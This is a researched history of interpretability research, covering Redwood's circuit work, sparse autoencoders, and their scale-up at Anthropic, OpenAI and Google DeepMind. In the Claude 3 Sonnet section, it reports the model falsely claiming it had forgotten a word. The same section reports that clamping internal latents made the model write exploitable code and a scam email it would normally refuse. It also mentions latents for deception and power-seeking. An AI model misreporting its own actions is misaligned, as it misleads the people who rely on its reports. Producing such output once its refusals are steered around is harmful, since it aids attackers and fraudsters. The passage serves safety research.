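Redwood became less confident in its explanations at about the time it was recruiting. A researcher who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing* said in a comment that the team began to realise around November 2022 that its explanations were substantially incomplete. He would have been inclined to regard them as basically correct if they had scored about 95 per cent on the tests, but they scored well below that, and he no longer knew how to interpret the results. He thought the explanations might be good enough for safety work, or might be so incomplete that they were useless.

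In a January 2024 review of *Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which had led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He described the results for the IOI circuit as "mediocre". He thought no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of what happens in a model larger than a toy, and he did not expect anyone to. He recommended that researchers who use a model's internals judge their methods by performance on downstream tasks instead.

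Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped develop the method, had meanwhile studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". Shlegeris and Greenblatt explain in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Greenblatt deliberately chose a behaviour that matters a good deal to a model's overall performance, rather than one that looked easy. He separated the contributions of individual words from those of combinations of words, and read a great deal of web text to work out what each one did. He found many overlapping rules of thumb, such as giving extra weight to capitalised words, and no simple way to write them down. The only obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions was to train another model. Most of this work remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it, and Greenblatt cautioned that the findings might not fully transfer to larger models.

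The evidence suggests that the main limit was the quality of the explanations, not the number of people. Redwood had expected a standard test to make it safe to divide the work among many researchers. But when its own staff tested explanations they had considered good, the scores were disappointing. Greenblatt's study also supports this conclusion, since a committed researcher with good tools could not produce a compact explanation. More people could have covered more behaviours, but nothing in the record suggests that their explanations would have been more complete.

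Shlegeris and Greenblatt now think Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time studying how quickly AI might advance and what a plan for AI safety should contain. He thinks that if Redwood was going to do interpretability, it should have worked more like biologists with the first microscope, testing simple hypotheses in straightforward ways and reporting whatever they saw. He still thinks the IOI paper helped the field, if only by showing that the results would not be as neat as researchers wanted.

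### The case for continuing

Researchers elsewhere kept looking for circuits and using the one Redwood had found. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to several published circuits. One passed a test of whether all its parts were necessary, but removing 20 per cent of the connections in two of the circuits made little difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the IOI task partly because its findings could be compared with the known circuit. But because the circuit is well known, an automated researcher that gives the right answer on it may be recalling the literature. In one answer included in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit with reference to published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

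Neel Nanda, who by 2025 was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gave the most direct reply to Redwood in a December 2023 debate with Shlegeris and Greenblatt. Their discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), was largely about how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover.

Greenblatt suggested that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99 per cent of its performance, measured as improvement over a crude baseline that uses only word frequencies. Even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over that baseline, because so much of predicting text consists of basic grammar and common phrases. By his rough calculation, which he said he should check, losing 2 per cent of GPT-4's performance on this scale would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90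 per cent might therefore cover only abilities that weaker and safer models already had.

Nanda doubted that researchers needed anything like 99 per cent. He argued that the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that matter for safety probably lie in a few crucial places, so explaining an important part of a model could be enough. He also thought that replacing activations can disturb a network in ways unrelated to whether the explanation is right. The sceptics asked why he blamed the test when the explanation might be wrong.

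Nanda's best example of an explained component was one of the two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the probability of the right name. Researchers he supervised had found that it generally makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text. This account recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect across ordinary text, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 per cent. Nanda took such findings as evidence that models have real, understandable structure. The sceptics accepted that models had more structure than a random network, but did not consider 30 to 40 per cent a complete explanation of even a single head.

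Nanda also suggested that superposition might have caused the untidy results, and that better sparse autoencoders could make the underlying structure clearer. The sceptics considered this a coherent reason to continue, but a different one from the claim that existing results were promising. Anyone who wanted to invest for this reason would have to argue that researchers could solve superposition. Greenblatt still thought the field was a reasonable bet for some resources.

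## Sparse autoencoders on small models, 2022–2023

The sparse autoencoders that Nanda hoped would tidy up the circuits were still new in December 2023. A small team had first tried them on a language model a year earlier, with unclear results. The method had since worked well enough on other small models that Anthropic announced it would try to scale it to frontier models, the most capable ones available. Independent researchers had also started using it.

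### Features that researchers had planted themselves

The work grew out of Anthropic's September 2022 study of superposition in tiny networks. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs *x*, in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. A network squeezed each input into a shorter list *h* and then tried to restore it:

*h* = *Wx*

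*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of learned weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of learned offsets. The network therefore uses the same direction to store a feature and to read it back. Without the ReLU, a network with 20 features and five dimensions kept only the five most important features, however sparse they were. With the ReLU, it kept more as the features became sparser. Negative offsets helped by letting the ReLU remove the faint signals that overlapping directions produced. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

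Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could build models without superposition, extract the features from ordinary models after training, or combine the two. Extraction would need dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes SAEs.

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried extracting features from superposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and added about five of them to make each data point. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE received only the sums. The researchers scored it by finding the latent closest in direction to each true feature and averaging the similarities.

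The researchers were slightly surprised that this simple method recovered almost all the features. It worked with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features, and with penalties across nearly a tenfold range. But when the penalty was too low, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still learn the wrong directions. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so a low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found them.

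The researchers instead looked for indirect signs of success, such as some latents never activating when a dictionary is larger than necessary. They then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and the signs did not match those from the artificial data. Even the largest dictionaries had no inactive latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions.

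Taken at face value, the results suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features, although its layers pass along lists of only 256 numbers. Conjecture stressed that the evidence was very weak, but warned that extracting so many features from the largest models might cost more than training them. In a later comment, Sharkey called the language model results underwhelming and said he strongly suspected the SAEs had needed more training. He regretted publishing the feature estimate because many people had read too much into it.

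The team had published early so that others could build on the work. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported the same success on artificial data and released its code openly because Conjecture's was proprietary. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had also replicated the result.

### A cheap test on two language models

Sharkey supervised the next project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). It used two open language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and concentrated on the residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to. Training a sparse autoencoder typically took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

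They scored the latents automatically. GPT-4 described each latent from a few passages, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean the description was no help. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

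On average, latents from the early layers of the smaller model scored well above individual neurons, random directions and directions found by two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs might work less well there, or that later features might be harder to describe from the input text alone.

They also tested whether the latents affected the output, using the name-choosing task that Redwood's researchers had studied. They ran the larger model on one sentence, replaced the values of some latents with those from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the second sentence. A given change took fewer replacements with the SAE than with principal component analysis, one of the older methods. In a separate test, removing a latent for apostrophes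 mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next.

The dictionaries still missed a lot of information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40. The method also worked less well on the MLP, the part of each layer that contains most of what researchers call neurons. Many latents there never activated.

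This was a small investment by the standards of AI research. The paper has five authors, and its acknowledgements list a grant from Open Philanthropy to one of them and support from the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, to another. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power, and OpenAI provided credits for using its models. The paper doesn't give the value of any of this support.

### Anthropic's one-layer transformer

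Anthropic had meanwhile been trying to train language models without superposition, and concluded that this would not eliminate polysemantic neurons. Suppose exactly one of four equally likely features is present, each feature calls for a different next word, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts correctly in that case but must spread its prediction over three words in the others. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model must always spread its prediction over two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

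The remaining option was to extract features from ordinary models. Anthropic chose sparse autoencoders over more powerful forms of dictionary learning partly because sparse autoencoders could handle very large datasets, and partly because its researchers worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself could not use.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used in a run. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Of those latents, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and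 292 activated extremely rarely and behaved oddly. The researchers excluded both groups from most of their analysis, leaving 3,636 latents.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) begins with a few latents chosen because they were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent at high activations. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone who studied only neurons would miss the Arabic feature.

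#### Blinded human ratings

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons blind to test whether ordinary latents were also interpretable. He scored 412 groups of examples from 162 latents and neurons, giving up to 14 points based on his confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the effects on the output, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis.

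The examples ranged from weak to strong activations, which matters because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning when a rater sees only its strongest activations. The gap between the medians is also too large for small errors of judgement to explain. But the ratings come from one person, who helped develop the method.

#### Automated scores

Anthropic's language model Claude did a similar job on a larger scale, writing a description of each latent or neuron from examples and then predicting activations on 60 new snippets of text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a latent or neuron made more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

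To check whether such patterns came from the text alone, Bricken and colleagues also trained another SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. However, they made this comparison by inspection, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained models.

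#### Interventions

The SAE learns only from the layer's activations, not from what the rest of the model does with them, so a latent's effect on the output is a separate check on its description. When the researchers set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held latents at high values while the model generated text, the text matched the latents' descriptions. These experiments give stronger evidence than the ratings do that the model uses what the latents represent, although the paper describes the experiments in detail for only a few latents.

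The researchers also replaced the whole layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5 per cent. These figures don't measure how much of the layer anyone understood, because a latent can improve the reconstruction without having a clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues expected each further gain to require more latents than the last.

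#### Similar latents in a second model

Finally, Anthropic trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, and trained an SAE on that too. The researchers matched each latent from the first model with the latent from the second whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, and the correlation for the Arabic latent was 0.91. This suggests that the latents are not accidents of one training run. But Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, because the two models had the same design and training data. They also recognised some latents from other studies, including one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters.

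The base64 latents also raised doubts about what a dictionary contains. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and a larger one had many more. The number of latents for a concept therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose, so "more than 4,000 features" describes the SAE better than it describes the model. One of the three base64 latents responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for, which supports the hope that SAEs can reveal unexpected properties.

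### "Engineering rather than science"

When Anthropic announced the paper, it wrote that, for the first time, it felt "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". It called interpretability one of its longest-term research bets on AI safety and said its next challenge was to scale the approach to frontier models. Anthropic would pay for that work, so this is the funder's own stated reason for it. The announcement gave no budget or staff numbers.

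The paper made the argument more cautiously. Bricken and colleagues expected much of the field's agenda to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and added that frontier AI companies have significant expertise in such problems. Anthropic, which published the paper, is one of those companies, so the conclusion favoured its own strengths.

Several results supported larger investment. Training on more data had made the latents seem sharper and easier to interpret. Increasing the dictionary size had continued to reveal rarer latents and preserved more of the layer's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues had already obtained interpretable latents in deeper models, and Anthropic said it had unpublished preliminary results consistent with theirs.

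Training larger SAEs was also an engineering problem. Bricken and colleagues considered a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large. Each of the million latents needs 10,000 weights to detect it and another 10,000 to reconstruct the activations, so the SAE for that one layer would have about 20 billion parameters. Since many features are rare, the SAE might also have to process a substantial fraction of the original model's training text. They thought training it could cost more than training the model.

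A one-layer model could not show whether the method would work as well in a deep one. In the small model, each latent's contribution to the next-word scores is approximately its activation multiplied by a fixed set of numbers, so researchers can read off its effect directly. In a deep model, later layers transform the latent's output first. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this made their results less likely to generalise. They took some reassurance from the work on deeper models, but there the method's advantage over others had almost disappeared by the last layer.

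Other gaps were scientific. The researchers had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, and wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark." They did not know how many latents or how much data a larger model would need, or whether the method would work on attention layers. Even with a perfect dictionary, they would still have to explain how the features interact. Anthropic had also not tested whether SAEs were better than a simpler method at a practical safety task.

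Sharkey remained optimistic about SAEs but listed several problems that extra computing power would not obviously solve. The directions an SAE separates may not be the ones the network uses, and a list of latents does not explain how they work together. He also expected the L1 penalty to make the entries systematically too small. Someone replying to him illustrated this with a single latent that has to reconstruct the number 2. If its entry is *x*, the loss might be (2 − *x*)² + *x*, which is lowest when *x* is 1.5, so even a perfectly trained SAE would reconstruct 2 as 1.5.

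The evidence justified trying SAEs on a larger model, which was the only way to answer several of these questions, but it was too narrow to settle the main scientific ones. Someone deciding how much to spend could reasonably have paid for SAEs on a few intermediate-sized models first, with tests of usefulness alongside the ratings.

### New projects outside the large companies

Interest was growing before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. By July, a researcher had reported tentatively finding more than 600 interpretable latents in a small language model. In August, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that Sharkey had joined, linked to Conjecture's report in an advertisement for interpretability engineers and scientists. Apollo evidently considered the report relevant, but it is unclear how much the report influenced the decision to hire.

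Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report had brought progress on superposition forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He thought it had also helped two teams explore different directions in parallel. This is his own estimate, but researchers rarely try to quantify what an exploratory result achieved.

Nanda replicated the work, and Anthropic published his summary with the paper, among comments it had invited from outside researchers. He trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. However, more than half of the latents activated extremely rarely and used almost the same direction to detect their inputs. That direction appeared again when he retrained from different random starting points, and he could not work out what it meant. He released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some rough code so that newcomers could examine latents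 without training an SAE themselves.

Other shared tools reduced the work further. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing neurons and latents and reading descriptions of them. A July 2023 discussion of the site already linked to Conjecture's report. SAELens and dictionary_learning are open software libraries for training and studying SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) cites dictionary_learning and Nanda's replication. The interpretability company Goodfire cites Conjecture's report in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, which describes applying SAEs to one of Meta's language models.

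Researchers also applied SAEs to speech recognition and to networks trained on games, where the results were not always encouraging. In March 2024, one project reported that its SAEs had found only nine of 180 board features in a network trained to play Othello. By April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was publishing updates on its own SAE work.

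## Anthropic and OpenAI scale sparse autoencoders to production models

Based on results from a one-layer model, Anthropic had said that the next obstacle was engineering. In May 2024 it published results from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were using at the time, and OpenAI followed in June with results from GPT-4. Both companies found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still produced interpretable latents in these much larger models. They also measured how the results changed with computing power, which allowed the first rough estimates of how much a more complete dictionary would need.

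### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layers, so the SAEs needed less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold its more abstract features. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size or how much compute the SAEs used.

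The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so doubling the latents with the same compute means halving the steps. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of the two and recorded the lowest loss at each level of compute. That loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, with the latents growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to decide how long to train the largest SAE.

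The larger SAEs did reach lower losses, as the trends predicted. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. However, a growing share of the latents were dead, which the researchers defined as never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents trained | Share dead | Live latents, approximately |
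|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to deception

One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, this latent was the most active each time. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations and found the strongest ones highly consistent with the latent's description. Some weaker activations were for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

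To test what the latent does, the researchers clamped it, or held it at a chosen value while the model ran. At ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A latent for errors in computer code provides more rigorous evidence. It responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other faults, such as division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a negative value, Claude predicted the output that some faulty code would have produced without the fault. Both effects are consistent with a latent that represents errors in code, and would be hard to explain if it merely tracked unusual text.

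The researchers had chosen these examples because they were striking or easy to check, so they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of both, and its descriptions of the latents predicted activations significantly better. Most latents also did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

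Other latents responded to security flaws, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Clamping the one for unsafe code made Claude write a program with a memory error that attackers can exploit. Clamping one for scam emails made it write a request for money that it would normally refuse to write. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped that latent to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

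Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer too much from this. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will represent betrayal, and representing lies is different from telling them. They wrote that they had found many features that seemed plausibly useful for safety but had not shown that any were. The steering experiments are also limited, because most set a latent to several times its maximum on ordinary text. They show which way the latent pushes the output but not how much it contributes in normal use.

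Anthropic also briefly compared its latents with probes, which take less compute. The researchers built each probe from the handful of examples they had used to find a latent, subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and steering with them usually failed even where steering with the latent had worked. But a probe built from so few examples is a weak baseline, and Templeton and colleagues did not claim that probes were worse in general.

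The researchers argued that a company pays to train a dictionary only once. After that, a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find a relevant latent, whereas each probe may need its own labelled dataset. A dictionary can also contain latents that the researchers might not have thought to look for, such as the one for inner conflict.

### What a complete dictionary would cost

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had extracted.

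Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had more than a 50% chance of having a latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

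The amount of training data has to grow too. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data required rises in proportion to the number of latents. Compute depends on latents multiplied by data, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would multiply both by about 83, and compute by nearly 7,000.

Templeton and colleagues gave no such figure, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the one layer they had studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. The result therefore supported more research on the method, but it was also a reason not to just train a larger SAE of the same kind.

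A model can represent a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. For example, it can represent New York City by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Larger dictionaries also split concepts, as they had with base64 in the one-layer model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, so some of the extra latents represented finer distinctions rather than new subjects.

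### Moving the data and hiring engineers

About three weeks after the paper, Anthropic wrote in a recruitment post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), that the training data had already reached 100 terabytes by the time of the one-layer study. To shuffle it, the team had split the work among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its share of the shuffled result. This took hours at first and later days.

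The replacement splits one enormous shuffle into many smaller ones. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and distributes it among, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, though the team still has to shuffle them together. If they are too large to fit in memory, the team can repeat the process. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle a petabyte (1,000 terabytes).

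Displaying the latents required a second system. For each of millions of latents, researchers wanted to see the passages that activated it most, along with a random selection of others, from a dataset of 100 million tokens. These passages were scattered across the dataset, so a job handling one group of latents could not easily read only the activations it needed. The team added a pass that first sorts the activations by group. The researchers could not inspect their results without this work, although none of it was novel computer science.

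Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024, and the company wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would increase the team by more than a third. Anthropic explained the hiring by saying that the team did not know whether SAEs would work when it started on them, and that it invested more in infrastructure for larger experiments as earlier ones made the researchers more confident. Because many ideas fail, Anthropic said, the team does not invest heavily in an idea's infrastructure until it sees some success.

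Few organisations have said so directly that early results led them to invest more. The account comes from a recruitment post and gives no figures for salaries or computing costs, but it shows that the team increased its investment in steps, running larger experiments after smaller ones had worked.

### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers worked on a similar scale with a different method. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. They ran GPT-4 on only 64 tokens at a time, which they thought might be too few to bring out its most interesting behaviour.

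OpenAI's SAE used TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest latent activations, so training needs no sparsity penalty. This removes the bias that leads an SAE with an L1 penalty to reconstruct 2 as 1.5. It also makes dictionaries of different sizes easier to compare, because researchers can set the same sparsity for each without tuning a penalty. At equal sparsity, TopK gave better reconstructions than the older ReLU design, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, however simple or complicated it is.

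The researchers also reduced the number of dead latents, which made up as much as 90 per cent of a dictionary without precautions. They initialized each latent to detect the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. They also added a loss term that gives dead latents a training signal again by using a few hundred of them to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. This term increased training compute by about 10 per cent. In the 16-million-latent SAE, only 7 per cent of the latents were dead by Anthropic's definition. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as large. The comparison shows how much waste better training can avoid, although it does not show which SAE was better, because the two came from different models.

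Size also created engineering problems here. The researchers split the largest SAE into 512 parts and wrote special software that skips most of the multiplications by zero. They wrote that training at the largest scale could be ten times slower without such work. They still lacked the compute to train the largest SAE until it stopped improving.

OpenAI released the code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a website for viewing latents. The paper includes no budget or commitment to further investment. Its authors worked in the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and they thanked a colleague for supporting the project after the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left.

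### A curve that forecasts the next run

OpenAI's researchers measured a normalised reconstruction error. An SAE that always guessed the average activations would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. When they plotted the error against compute, it followed a power law, except for the smallest SAEs. They also fitted a formula for the error that SAEs of different sizes would reach if training continued until they stopped improving:

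*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

Here *n* is the number of latents and *k* is the number active on each token. With *k* set at 32, the formula reduces to approximately:

*L* = 1.49*n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that no number of extra latents will lower. The formula gives these values:

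| Latents | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1.05 million | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Halving the reducible part takes about 70 times as many latents, since 70 raised to the power −0.163 is about one-half. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens required rose roughly as *n*^0.65, so 70 times as many latents would need about 16 times as much text and about 1,100 times as much compute. Starting from 131,000 latents, that would reduce the total error only from 0.42 to 0.31, because the irreducible part stays the same. Very large dictionaries may need even more compute, since the researchers noted that the token requirement must eventually grow faster than this trend, or each latent would have almost no examples to train on.

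They had not expected a floor, but including one substantially improved the fit, possibly because some of the activations are unstructured noise, which no dictionary can describe in a few directions.

Even so, such a curve makes it easier to argue for an SAE ten times larger than any before it. Researchers can run cheap experiments, predict the error of the expensive run, and then check the prediction. Language model developers had planned training this way for several years, so both companies were familiar with the reasoning. The curve also lets researchers point to a number that improves predictably instead of answering the awkward question of whether anyone will understand the model.

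Neither company has said that it used a scaling curve to set a budget. Anthropic reported using its trends to divide a given amount of compute between latents and training steps. OpenAI's results suggested that keeping up with larger models would get harder. At a fixed *k*, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly for those models as the SAEs grew.

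### Why a lower error may not help

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but reconstructing activations is not the purpose of training an SAE. OpenAI's researchers described an extreme case in which a dictionary has an unlimited number of latents but only one is active at a time. Such a dictionary could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector and reconstruct all of them perfectly without revealing anything about their structure. Reconstruction is easier with a larger dictionary, so part of the fall in error as the dictionary grows is to be expected.

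The two goals can also conflict in ordinary use. Raising *k* lowers the reconstruction error, but OpenAI found that it also made simple explanations based on token patterns less accurate for the latents. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they did not understand. They considered it unclear how to balance reconstruction against sparsity, or how to tell whether the balance was a good one.

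Automated scores for explanations also have faults. OpenAI's researchers described a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score on a common test, because the score depends mostly on covering the cases where the feature is active and little on avoiding false alarms. This problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific and researchers most need reliable scores.

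OpenAI therefore tested its SAEs in other ways. On GPT-2 small, the researchers checked whether single latents could perform 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment, and whether deleting a latent affected only a few possible next words. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both. This is better evidence for scaling than the error curve alone, although it comes mostly from a small model. When the researchers looked at random activations in GPT-4 instead of the strongest ones, they found that many latents still responded to a mixture of things. They believed better techniques and greater scale might solve this.

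The choice of baseline also changes how complete a dictionary looks. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, the model kept 98.2 per cent of its performance, measured against a version with those activations set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers preferred a measure based on training compute. A model that predicted text as well as the altered GPT-4 would need 10 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

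An SAE that could be described as capturing 98 per cent of GPT-4 could also be described as throwing away the benefit of nine-tenths of the model's training. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of informal posts, that many people outside interpretability do not realise how large this loss is. He estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who want to trace how latents interact have to insert SAEs at several layers at once, which may make the loss worse.

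### The next five hurdles

In May 2023, Olah wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team at Anthropic was concentrating on superposition. In July 2024, he wrote in "The Next Five Hurdles", an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem. He now thought researchers had made very significant progress on it, and cited the small-model studies of 2023 and the two scale-ups of 2024.

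Five problems remained:

- **Missing features.** Claude knows about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the largest dictionary had latents only for some of the city's neighbourhoods. Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained. He compared them to dark matter, and thought that some might be so rare that researchers could never isolate them without a much more efficient method.
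- **Cross-layer superposition.** A model may spread one feature over several layers, so an SAE that reads a single layer may see only part of it.
- **Attention superposition.** A model may spread one operation over many attention heads, much as it spreads features over neurons.
- **Interference weights.** When features overlap, the weights can suggest connections between them that are only side effects of the overlap. Researchers who trace circuits need to tell these from the real ones.
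- **Zooming out.** Even a complete and accurate list of millions of features and connections would not amount to an understanding of the whole model.

A bigger dictionary for one layer would help only with the first of these. Olah was still optimistic, because researchers had barely explored most of the problems and he thought there might be easy progress to make. Superposition had often blocked work on other questions, whereas teams could tackle these five in parallel. His reasoning supports paying more people to try different ideas, but only partly supports spending more on compute.

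A year later, at least one of the five was still a serious obstacle. By then Anthropic could trace why a model gave a particular response to a particular prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called interference weights a central issue in moving from such single cases to a broader account of how the model works.

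## Google DeepMind's large release of autoencoders and its change of course

Google DeepMind committed to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at about the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI, and less than a year later its researchers said the field had probably invested too much in them. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. The results in the same update were mixed. SAE latents sometimes gave better steering directions than an existing method, but in other cases the team struggled to make them work. Experiments on language models were slow, and the researchers had no list of true features to check their results against. They tried small artificial networks instead, but some were too difficult to set up and others were too simple to be informative.

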